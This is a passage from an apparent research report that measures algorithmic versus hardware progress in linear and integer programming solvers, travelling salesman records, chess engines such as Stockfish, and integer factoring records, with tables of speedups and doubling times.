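The search solved five LPs, each called a *node*. A *cutting plane* can avoid the branching. Halving the carpentry limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and adding the painting limit and dividing by four gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can't exceed 4. Adding x + y ≤ 4 to the LP excludes the plan with 1.5 cabinets without excluding any whole-number plan, and the new optimum is four tables.

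Newer solvers can need far fewer nodes on large models. Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a supply-chain model on which the 1997 version of CPLEX needed 489,870 nodes, while the 2007 version added 215 cuts and needed 12.

*Presolve* simplifies the model before the search. Suppose x and y can be any integers, and the task is to maximise x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Branch and bound never finishes, because raising one variable and lowering the other always opens a new branch. Presolve divides the constraint by two and rounds the right-hand side down, which gives x + y ≤ 0, so the maximum is 0. Bixby found this flaw in a customer's model with only 51 variables, after a solver had explored 32 million nodes in 1.4 days without progress.

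### The 43-million-fold speedup

*Designing a Digital Future* (December 2010), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), contains a much-quoted example of algorithmic progress. It reports that a benchmark production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and LP algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speedup, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. PCAST credited the example to Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. The *New York Times* then reported it as Grötschel's research, in an article that insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes.

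The numbers match the results of a test by Robert Bixby, a co-founder of CPLEX and Gurobi. In November 2002, he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using a 2 GHz Pentium 4. The run took 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, so the 2003 version was about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

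If a 1988 computer was 1,000 times slower than the Pentium, 29.8 days becomes 82 years. So the 82 years is calculated, not measured, and a 1988 computer would almost certainly have lacked the memory to run the model. Grötschel also acknowledged in the lecture slides *Solving Linear Programs* (2013) that he took much information and some slides from Bixby. The 43-million-fold figure therefore almost certainly rests on this one model.

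Bixby also measured an average over a whole set of models, which *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports.

| Speedup | Single model, 1988–2003 | Average of test set, 1988–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 43,500 | 3,300 |
| Computers | about 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Both | about 43 million | about 5.3 million |

The single model gained 13 times as much from algorithms as the average model did. On average, algorithms contributed 11.7 doublings in speed and computers 10.6, so each doubled speed about every year and a half. Even the average algorithmic gain of 3,300 times is slightly high, since it counts the fastest of three methods for each model, and a user can't know in advance which that will be. The average has also been misreported. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* credits LP algorithms alone with a five-million-fold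 gain, but that figure combines the gains from algorithms and computers.

In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex method, the field generally believed that LP software had little room left to improve. Karmarkar's paper revived interest in LP as a whole, and developers then greatly improved the simplex method as well.

The rapid progress ended around 2004. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since that year, and said much the same in 2017. By 2022 Bixby had revised this view, reporting no significant improvement until about 2015, after which simplex became about three times faster on large models over seven years. That is one doubling every 4.4 years, about a third of the earlier pace. The stagnation also matters for MILP, because about 2 percent of real-world MILPs are hard mainly due to the LPs inside them.

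### How much faster MILP solvers became

PCAST also mentioned a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain for MILP between 1991 and 2008, a figure with a much broader base. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real-world models, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the models that at least one version solved, counted each failure as 30,000 seconds, and calculated the geometric mean of the speedups. Multiplying these means gives about 29,500.

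The largest single step came in 1998, when one release made CPLEX more than ten times faster. Commercial solvers had adopted almost none of the useful ideas published over about thirty years, until CPLEX's developers worked through the backlog. Bixby and Rothberg later tested the solver with one type of cut switched off at a time. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance suffered most without the oldest type, which Ralph Gomory had introduced in 1960. Much of the progress recorded in the 1990s therefore came from implementing existing research rather than from new ideas.

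Multiplying consecutive speedups also makes the total hard to interpret. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the same first and last versions, which found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 over 1,734 models. This figure is too low because the 1991 version solved just 15 percent of the models in time, and each failure counted as only 30,000 seconds. But Bixby's total may be too high for a typical model, because newer versions could solve harder models, which then entered the calculation and tend to gain more. The direct comparison implies a doubling time of 2.6 years, and Bixby's total implies 1.1 years.

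Bixby continued the series with Gurobi, whose first release in 2009 was about as fast as the 2007 version of CPLEX. *Optimization and OR* (Grötschel, 2024) shows Bixby's chart extended to 2023, with a total speedup of 6.4 million times.

| Period | Speedup from software | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 (CPLEX) | 29,500 | 1.1 years |
| 2009–2017 (Gurobi) | 43 | 1.5 years |
| 2017–2023 (Gurobi) | about 5 | 2.6 years |

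Without the 1998 release, the doubling time for the first period would have been about 1.4 years, so the real slowdown seems to have come after 2017. All the data in the series come from people who sold the software, and they have the problem with time limits that Hernandez and Brown pointed out. The series should still be a fair guide to changes in pace, as long as the measurement method stayed the same.

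In 2017 Bixby used these figures to answer the time-leap question for MILP. He calculated that a modern solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a modern computer. The calculation used average gains, and nobody tested the result on a 1991 computer.

### Koch and colleagues' comparison of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from several vendors, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new solver for each instance. The old solvers, released between 2000 and 2003, were CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for LP only, MOSEK 3.2. The new solvers, released between 2017 and 2020, were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0, Xpress 8.11 and, for LP only, MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4. Koch and colleagues chose this approach because an earlier test had found that the three leading MILP solvers were about equally fast on average but differed by up to a factor of 1,000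 on single instances. All solvers ran with default settings.

The 60 LP instances came mostly from public benchmarks, but Koch and colleagues added three energy models that had never appeared in one. The 339 MILP instances came from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library dating from 1992. They excluded MILP instances that the new solvers could not finish in six hours or that ran too quickly to time properly.

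To measure hardware progress, Koch and colleagues ran unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a 3.6 GHz Intel i7. The i7 was 21 times faster on 33 LPs and about 20 times faster on 16 network problems. When its other cores were busy, it was between nine and ten times faster on the network problems, according to a table in their slides. To measure software progress, they ran old and new solvers on the i7 for up to 24 hours per instance.

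| Source of progress, about 2001–2020 | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 20 | 4.6 years |
| LP algorithms | 9 | 6.3 years |
| MILP algorithms | 50 | 3.5 years |

Including gains from hardware, LP solving became about 180 times faster and MILP solving about 1,000 times faster, so a MILP that took 15 minutes to solve in 2001 later took about a second.

Bixby's account of a decade without progress in LP and the ninefold gain found by Koch and colleagues rest on different measurements. Bixby looked at individual algorithms. Koch and colleagues started from solvers released before 2004 and often found that the best available choice had become faster even though no single solver's algorithm had. They also let the new solvers use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one, so some of the ninefold and fiftyfold gains came from hardware that old programs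 could not exploit. LP algorithms still improved far more slowly than in Bixby's 1988–2004 test, so an estimate of r for LP will depend heavily on which period it uses.

Speedups on individual instances vary enormously around the averages. The speedups below compare the old solvers on the old computer with the new solvers on the new one, so they include hardware improvements.

| Instance | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Speedup | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
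|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 198 | 3.50 | 57 | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| air05 | 440 | 2.11 | 209 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
| qiu | 1,393 | 1.49 | 935 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
| bell5 | 411 | 0.03 | 13,700 | 687,056 | 915 |
| neos-1171737 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 43,725 | 28,354 | 1 |

Dividing each speedup by 20 to remove the hardware gain leaves a software speedup of about 3 times for mas76 and about 2,200 times for neos-1171737. The difference comes mostly from the number of nodes. The new solvers finished neos-1171737 without branching, but on mas76 they still needed about 40 percent as many nodes as the old ones. Using only the last row as an example would give a speedup as dramatic as the one from Bixby's production-planning model.

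The average speedup of 50 also leaves out most of the progress, because it covers only the 105 MILP instances that both generations solved. The old solvers could not finish 149 of 240 instances from the 2017 edition of MIPLIB within a day. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149, and less than ten minutes on 123 of them. The average speedup on the 149 must therefore exceed 830, but Koch and colleagues decline to use that number as an estimate because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

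Other choices in the study favour the new solvers. The 2017 benchmark set included only instances that at least one solver of that time could solve within four hours, so it left out harder instances on which the new solvers might also have failed. Developers have also tuned their solvers on MIPLIB for years, and one of the four researchers works for FICO, which sells Xpress. These factors could not plausibly explain why 149 instances that the old solvers could not solve now take a few minutes each, but they do mean that a company with an unusual model should expect less improvement.

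More computing would have helped the old solvers little, since running them for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more instances. In the SAT time-leap experiment, new software and a new computer each added about the same number of solved instances, but in MILP, software seems to have done far more than hardware to make instances solvable. Despite progress in both, five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved in 2022. Researchers had used 103,680 cores on one of them, t1717, and found a better solution but did not prove it optimal.

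Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns because each new algorithmic idea helped a smaller share of instances than earlier ones, though they noted that every release still brought significant improvements.

### Travelling salesman records

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Its records show how far exact search can reach when researchers concentrate on one type of MILP. Each pair of cities gets a variable that is 1 if the route uses that connection and 0 otherwise, and the route must use exactly two connections at every city. An LP with only these rules tends to produce several separate loops. The solver then picks a loop and adds a cut that requires the route to leave the cities in that loop. There are astronomically many possible cuts, but the solver adds only those that the current plan violates.

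Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson solved a 49-city problem this way in 1954, adding the cuts by hand. Grötschel lists the records since then, including these:

| Year | Cities |
|---|---|
| 1954 | 49 |
| 1977 | 120 |
| 1987 | 532 |
| 1991 | 2,392 |
| 1994 | 7,397 |
| 1998 | 13,509 |
| 2004 | 24,978 |
| 2006 | 85,900 |

From 1977 to 2006, the record number of cities doubled about every three years. Faster computers alone could not have done this. If a method's running time grew by even 10 percent with each added city, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 145 more cities in the same time. Better cuts slowed the growth in running time, at least on the instances that set records. The records don't show whether solvers can handle every problem of the same size or how much computing each record took.

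Progress in exact solutions has been slower since 2006. Grötschel's 2024 lecture includes a shortest tour of 109,399 stars, 27 percent more points than the 2006 record. Solutions with a small guaranteed error exist for much larger problems. For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a tour provably at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest.

### GPUs and current solvers

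Graphics processing units (GPUs) perform thousands of simple operations at once. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used them. GPUs are poorly suited to the simplex method, which takes small steps that each depend on the one before, and to interior-point methods, which spend their time solving systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero.

*First-order methods* replace these steps with a much larger number of simple ones. In the workshop example, the method would start with any plan and a guessed price for a day of carpentry and a day of painting. In each round, it raises the planned output of any product whose profit exceeds the cost of its labour at those prices, and lowers the output of the others. It also raises the price of labour that the plan overuses and lowers the price of labour that it leaves idle. The prices settle at $75 for carpentry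 and $50 for painting. At those prices the available labour is worth exactly $2,100, the profit of the best plan, which proves that no plan can earn more. Each round needs little more than multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, and a GPU can split that work among thousands of cores.

First-order methods get close to the optimum quickly, but they may need very many rounds to reach it exactly, and they don't usually end on a corner. Branch and bound needs a corner so that the dual simplex method can restart from it at the next node. Interior-point methods don't usually end on a corner either, so they finish with *crossover*, which moves the plan to one. Crossover is essentially a sequential simplex calculation, and Bixby noted in 2012 that it was taking up a growing share of the total time as the rest of the work spread over more cores. GPUs should therefore help most with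 very large LPs that need only an approximate answer, and less with MILP.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues list GPU acceleration among the main recent advances in solvers. They also describe the quick rise of new Chinese solvers, including COPT, which Cardinal Operations launched in 2019, and MindOpt, which Alibaba released in 2020. Some of these solvers now rank among the best for simplex, interior-point and MILP. One of the survey's authors works for Alibaba, but the rankings come from benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University runs independently of the vendors. The rankings show that a new team can catch up with decades of commercial development within a few years. They don't show how much faster the best solver has become since 2020, because they compare current solvers with each other.

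Open-source solvers have had a more uneven record. In the slides on their study, Koch and colleagues reported very little progress in open-source LP solvers, with HiGHS the first to challenge the established solver, CLP. For MILP, Bixby praised SCIP in 2012 for gains as impressive as those of the commercial solvers. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) presents a new release of SCIP, which includes the first open-source "delta debugger" for MILP solvers. This tool shrinks a model on which a solver fails to a much smaller one that triggers the same fault, so that developers can find the error.

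## Chess engines

A MILP solver can often prove that its plan is the best one, but a chess engine can rarely prove this about a move, because most games are far too long to search to the end. Researchers therefore measure engines by their results against one another. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984, when the top program ran on a 4 MHz processor. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program's rating rose fairly steadily from then until 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years of normal progress. The association had added a new program, Rybka 3, and faster computers at the same time, so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

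### How an engine chooses a move

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine gives each resulting position a score, which is positive if White stands better.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 | not needed |

Black would answer A with the second reply, so A is worth +1. Black's first reply to B already limits White to −2, so B can't be better than A, whatever the second reply leads to. Choosing the move with the best score against the best reply is called *minimax*, and skipping the position after Black's second reply to B is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Like the bounds in branch and bound, alpha-beta pruning discards only options that can't beat the best one found so far.

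The share of positions that alpha-beta pruning can skip grows quickly with depth. If every position has 35 legal moves, a search of eight half-moves (four turns for each player) ends in about 2.3 trillion positions. With pruning, the engine needs to evaluate only about 3 million of them if it always tries the best move first. To get close to this ideal move order, engines search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use each pass to decide which moves to try first in the next.

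The scores come from an *evaluation function*, which estimates who has the better position without searching further. For decades programmers wrote these functions by hand. The functions added up the pieces on each side and adjusted for features such as an exposed king.

Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed engine that has been among the strongest for more than a decade, searches far deeper than alpha-beta pruning alone would allow. It skips many moves that look poor and searches doubtful ones less deeply. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts are guesses. According to the project's FAQ, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per position at depth 50 and can miss a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would find.

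### Turning ratings into computing

The Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. Draws reduce the rating differences between strong engines. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79, a convincing victory that corresponds to a lead of only 60 points.

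To express a rating gain as algorithmic progress, a researcher needs to know how much extra computing would have produced the same gain. Erdil and colleagues used this formula for Stockfish:

efficiency gain = exp(ΔElo / 143)

On this measure, a gain of 99 Elo is equivalent to doubling the computing power, and a gain of 300 Elo to increasing it about eightfold. Stockfish's efficiency, measured this way, grew by 55 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. These gains were then compared with the amount of testing behind them.

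The formula assumes that every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, as in Grace's chess example. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds the same pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in chess and these other fields to computing power.

The number of points per doubling is much less certain. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant of 143 to Erdil and colleagues. It matches a measurement in *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, that a program running 1 percent faster gains 1.43 Elo. But the wiki recommends this rule only for speedups below about 5 percent in games where each player has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. In 10-second games the gain is 2.10 Elo, which would make a doubling worth 146 Elo. An older rule of thumb puts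 a doubling at 50 to 70 Elo. The forum post *Elo versus speed* traces that rule to a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, and reports tests of three engines in fast games where a doubling gained from 60 to 228 Elo.

The Stockfish developers have also measured efficiency directly, by giving an older version more time until it plays as well as a newer one. In the 60-second games, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo, which the formula converts to a threefold efficiency gain. But Stockfish 17 still led by 46 Elo when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time. The developers put the break-even point at 16 times, apparently by extrapolation, since their published matches stop at eight. The formula therefore seems to understate this gain by a factor of five. With more balanced opening positions, more games are drawn and the formula understates the gain even more. Stockfish 17 led by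 only 72 Elo in those games, which converts to a factor of 1.6, even though Stockfish 14 needed about as much extra time as before.

### New programs on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how a modern engine would have played on 1990s computers. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already powerful enough for a task but the software to do it is still missing. In the first version of the experiment, Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, could examine.

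Stockfish 8 played at about 3,000 Elo even when limited to the computing power of a 1997 home computer. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850 that year when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop computer from 1994.

Hippke published more detailed results the following year in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Hippke started with a rating of 3,302 from a public rating list, at 17.5 million positions per move. Stockfish 8 then played matches against a copy of itself that had half as much time, and Hippke repeated the halving twelve times. Each row in the table below uses an eighth of the computing of the row above.

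| Positions per move | Elo | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 21 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 70 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 105 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 271 |

No single conversion from Elo to computing fits this table. A figure of 99 Elo per doubling is about right near the middle, but nearly five times too high at the top and much too low at the bottom. How the gain from a doubling changes also depends on the engine. For Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, the gain fell below 70 Elo at around 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

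The second post also changed the estimate of when Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, about nine years before ordinary PC engines reached that level. This revision is hard to reconcile with the speeds published in the same post. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second. At the 22.5 seconds per move used in the baseline games, it would examine about 140,000 positions per move, enough for a rating of nearly 3,000. The original estimate of 1994 therefore looks more accurate.

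Neither date is precise. In the first experiment, Hippke did not reduce the memory to match the old machines. Kasparov earned his rating against humans, while Stockfish 8's rating came from games against other engines. According to the Stockfish FAQ, ratings from different groups of opponents are difficult to compare. Still, an error of 100 Elo at Kasparov's level would change the computing required by a factor of about two, much smaller than the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Hippke found between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the time.

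### Old programs on new computers

The reverse experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, is harder because old engines lose too often. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. A score of zero puts no upper limit on the rating gap, so Hippke could not tell from the match how much the faster computer had helped Rebel.

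Hippke then compared two versions of the same engine that were closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, a gain that came from better algorithms. Hardware contributed less, since good desktop processors became only eight times faster at running Stockfish over the same period.

Measured in Elo, the shares of progress due to algorithms and to computing depend on the rating list. Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo from eight times the computing, which is half of the gap between the two versions on a list that includes many engines, but only 30 percent of the gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concluded that algorithms explained 50 to 70 percent of the progress. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke expected longer games to give similar results. The later tests of Stockfish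 17 cast doubt on that, since Stockfish 14 needed six times as much time to match it in 10-second games and about 16 times as much in 60-second games.

Over longer periods, extra computing may not be enough for an old program to match a new one. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, Zhukov (2025) shared the result of a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish that did not yet use a neural network. Both ran on a single core of a 2020 computer. Fruit had 1,000 times as much time and still lost heavily.

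### Absolute improvement and adaptation

Hippke's 2021 experiments were a response to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had offered prizes for them. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Two matches can separate the first part from the third:

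1. **Start from the old engine on its own computer.** Find how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. This measures absolute improvement at the task for which programmers designed the old engine.
2. **Start from the new engine on its own computer.** Find how much computing the old engine needs to beat it. This measures absolute improvement and adaptation together.

Christiano's first comparison used Hippke's graphs and took Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, as the target. Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware progress was clearly larger than software progress at this level of play.

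The order reverses if the target is the 2015 level of play. Better software was essential because old algorithms could hardly reach that level on any computer. In the match with Fruit, even 1,000 times as much computing power did not close a 15-year gap.

Hippke's table helps explain why the target matters so much. At the top, Stockfish 8 needs eight times the computing to gain 62 Elo, so a software improvement that adds 62 Elo there is equivalent to a computer eight times faster. At the bottom, where each doubling of computing adds 271 Elo, the same gain is equivalent to only 17 percent more computing.

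A 50-fold gain over about 21 years means efficiency doubled every 3.7 years, close to the 3.5 years that Koch and colleagues found for MILP. Christiano considered absolute improvement the important quantity for predicting what a huge increase in research effort would achieve. With a fixed stock of computers, AI researchers could not adapt their software to bigger machines, so the 50-fold figure is a better guide to that case than the gains at modern levels of play.

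It may still be too low, because hardly anyone tries to improve engines for slow computers. The forum thread mentions the Mephisto Nigel Short, a dedicated chess computer from the early 1990s with a 5 MHz processor and a rating of 1,950. One participant, Uri Blass, guessed that today's knowledge could add at least 200 Elo on the same hardware, but that nobody would do the work without pay.

Christopher Whittington, another participant, objected that most software progress in chess became possible only through faster processors and larger memories. For example, Stockfish builds tables of information about a position during the first milliseconds of its search, which a slow computer with little memory could not do. Ice4, an engine mentioned in the thread, is some evidence against the part about memory, because its entire program fits into 4,096 bytes and it has a rating of 3,151 on a public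 list. However, ice4 runs on modern processors, and the 4,096-byte limit applies to the size of the program rather than the memory it uses while playing.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network, is a clearer case of adaptation. It needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a slow computer, but Hippke found that it gained slightly more from additional computing. Such scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used, also matter in training AI models.

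### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish used an evaluation function that programmers wrote by hand and tuned over many years. In August of that year, the developers added a small neural network that had learned from examples to score positions. They call it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes the position of only one or a few pieces, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers later turned off this shortcut as a test, Stockfish examined 46 percent fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo.

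Even with the shortcut, the first version of the network roughly halved the speed of the search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The network more than made up for this by evaluating each position more accurately. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain over the hand-written function of 93 Elo in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, and 89 Elo in 40,000 longer games on eight threads.

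The gain grew as the developers improved the network. In a tournament between Stockfish versions, played from three sets of opening positions, Stockfish 12, the first release with a network, was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11. Stockfish 11 had gained 24 to 32 Elo over its predecessor. The next three releases after Stockfish 12, up to Stockfish 15 in 2022, gained 42 to 78 Elo each.

The developers have since reported these gains over the previous major release:

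| Release | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | up to 50 |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | up to 46 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | up to 46 |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | up to 44 |

Much of this work went into the networks. The developers removed the hand-written function in Stockfish 16.1 (2024), and in Stockfish 18 they gave the network direct information about which pieces are under threat.

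Elo is a poor guide to progress in this table because the best engines draw so many of their games. Progress looks slower than between 2020 and 2022, but Stockfish 14 needs six times as long to match Stockfish 17 in shorter games and 16 times as long in longer ones. The two versions are about three years apart, so efficiency doubled every 15 months by the first figure and every 9 or 10 months by the second. Both rates are much faster than the doubling every 3.7 years for 1995-level play, although the larger gain in longer games suggests that part of the progress is adaptation to more computing.

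Some of the computing has also moved from playing to training. The networks in Stockfish 18 learned from more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and those in Stockfish 19 from hundreds of billions. The conversion from Elo counts only the computing an engine uses while it plays, so it counts the whole benefit of training as software efficiency. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 for the comparison with Fritz partly to avoid this problem. The effect is more striking in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search, while older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters.

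### Matches against earlier versions

Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one. This detects tiny improvements reliably, but adding up the gains exaggerates progress against other opponents. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 was 631 Elo stronger than Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, but 379 Elo stronger on a rating list that includes many engines. A likely reason is that two versions of one engine judge most positions alike, so the newer one can repeatedly exploit the few differences, whereas an unrelated engine has other strengths and weaknesses.

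The exponential in the conversion formula magnifies the difference:

| Method | Elo gap | Efficiency gain over 8 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 82 | 1.3 years |
| List with many engines | 379 | 14 | 2.1 years |
| Extra computing needed by Stockfish 3 | not used | 32 | 1.6 years |

The direct measurement in the last row is the most trustworthy because it needs no conversion from Elo. However, it comes from a match between two versions of Stockfish, so the factor might be different against an unrelated opponent.

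Hippke's table for Stockfish 8 has the same weakness, because the engine played against slower copies of itself. If self-play exaggerated the losses, Stockfish 8 would have been stronger on old computers than the table indicates, and absolute improvement would have been more than 50-fold.

Testing against one fixed old version avoids adding up many small gains, but the old version eventually becomes too weak. In 2020, one testing site was still playing every new build against Stockfish 7. In the forum thread *Stockfish developmental progess on pause?* (2020), Guenther Simon argued that Stockfish 7 was too weak to give reliable results against Stockfish 12. The choice of opening positions adds more uncertainty. Stockfish 15 beat Stockfish 7 by between 555 and 661 Elo, depending on the set of openings, which the formula converts to efficiency gains of 48 and 102.

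## Factoring large integers

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Unlike chess, factoring has a simple absolute measure of progress, which is the size of the largest number anyone has factored. Anyone can check an answer with one multiplication, but no published method finds the answer in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, or that a fast method is impossible. It belongs with the other cases because it is a search problem with a public record going back decades. That record exists largely because the security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard.

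Most of that record consists of challenge numbers that the company RSA began publishing in 1991, each the product of two large secret primes. Their names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, while RSA-768 has 768 bits, which is only 232 digits.

### From trial division to the number field sieve

Trial division tries one prime after another. The two factors of RSA-240 have 120 digits each, so this method would have to try nearly all the primes below 10^119, which no computer could do.

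The *quadratic sieve*, which Carl Pomerance introduced in 1981, looks instead for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. For 1,817 it could go like this:

1. **Collect relations.** Square the whole numbers just above the square root of 1,817, subtract 1,817, and keep the results that have only small prime factors. Here 43² gives 32 = 2⁵, and 47² gives 392 = 2³ × 7². The result for 44² is 7 × 17, which the method discards if the limit is 7.
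2. **Combine them into a square.** Neither 32 nor 392 is a square, but their product is 2⁸ × 7² = 112², because each prime now appears an even number of times.
3. **Take the difference.** 43 × 47 leaves a remainder of 204 when divided by 1,817. So 204² and 112² leave the same remainder, and 1,817 divides 204² − 112², which equals 92 × 316.
4. **Extract a factor.** The largest common factor of 92 and 1,817 is 23, and 1,817 = 23 × 79.

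Factoring a large number takes millions of relations or more, and finding the right combination becomes a huge linear algebra problem. Relations also become rare, because the results in the first step are so large. For a 240-digit number they have about 120 digits, and very few numbers of that size have only small prime factors. The *number field sieve*, which grew out of a 1988 idea by John Pollard, replaces each result with a pair of much smaller numbers. Both must have only small prime factors, but for large inputs this is still far more likely than one much larger number having only small prime factors.

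Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) factored RSA-240 this way and report the work in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*. They spent 76 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) choosing the polynomials that generate the pairs, 794 collecting 8.9 billion relations, and 83 doing linear algebra on a matrix with 282 million rows.

### Subexponential running time

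If N is the number to factor and ln is the natural logarithm, the number of steps grows roughly as follows:

- Quadratic sieve: exp((ln N)^(1/2) (ln ln N)^(1/2))
- Number field sieve: exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The important difference is the power of ln N, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

| Method | Steps for 100 digits | Steps for 200 digits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 10^50 | 10^100 | 10^50 |
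| Quadratic sieve | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 51 million |
| Number field sieve | 6.8 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 600,000 |

Both sieves have *subexponential* running times, which grow more slowly than any exponential function of the number of digits but faster than any fixed power of it. Trial division needs ten times as many steps for every two extra digits, whatever the size of the number. With the number field sieve, adding ten digits to a 100-digit number multiplies the work by about 5, but adding ten to a 260-digit number multiplies it by only 2.6.

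The formulas leave out smaller terms, so they predict growth better than totals. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026) ran the quadratic sieve on graphics processors. RSA-100 took 51 seconds on one GPU, and RSA-155 took 701 GPU-hours, which is about 49,000 times as much GPU time. The formula predicts about 33,000 times as much. For the number field sieve, the formula predicts that RSA-250 takes 2.7 times as much computation as RSA-240, and Boudot and colleagues used 2.8 times as many core-years.

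### The records

A new record can come from a method with a better exponent, better engineering of the same method, or more computing power. The table lists selected records and the work each would need under the number field sieve formula.

| Year | Number | Digits | Estimated work (RSA-155 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | 0.03 |
| 1999 | RSA-155 | 155 | 1 |
| 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | 6,100 |
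| 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 14,000 |
| 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 37,000 |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 96,000 |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 250,000 |

A team with hundreds of volunteers factored RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve. Every later record in the table used the number field sieve, so the 250,000-fold increase since 1999 came entirely from engineering and computing.

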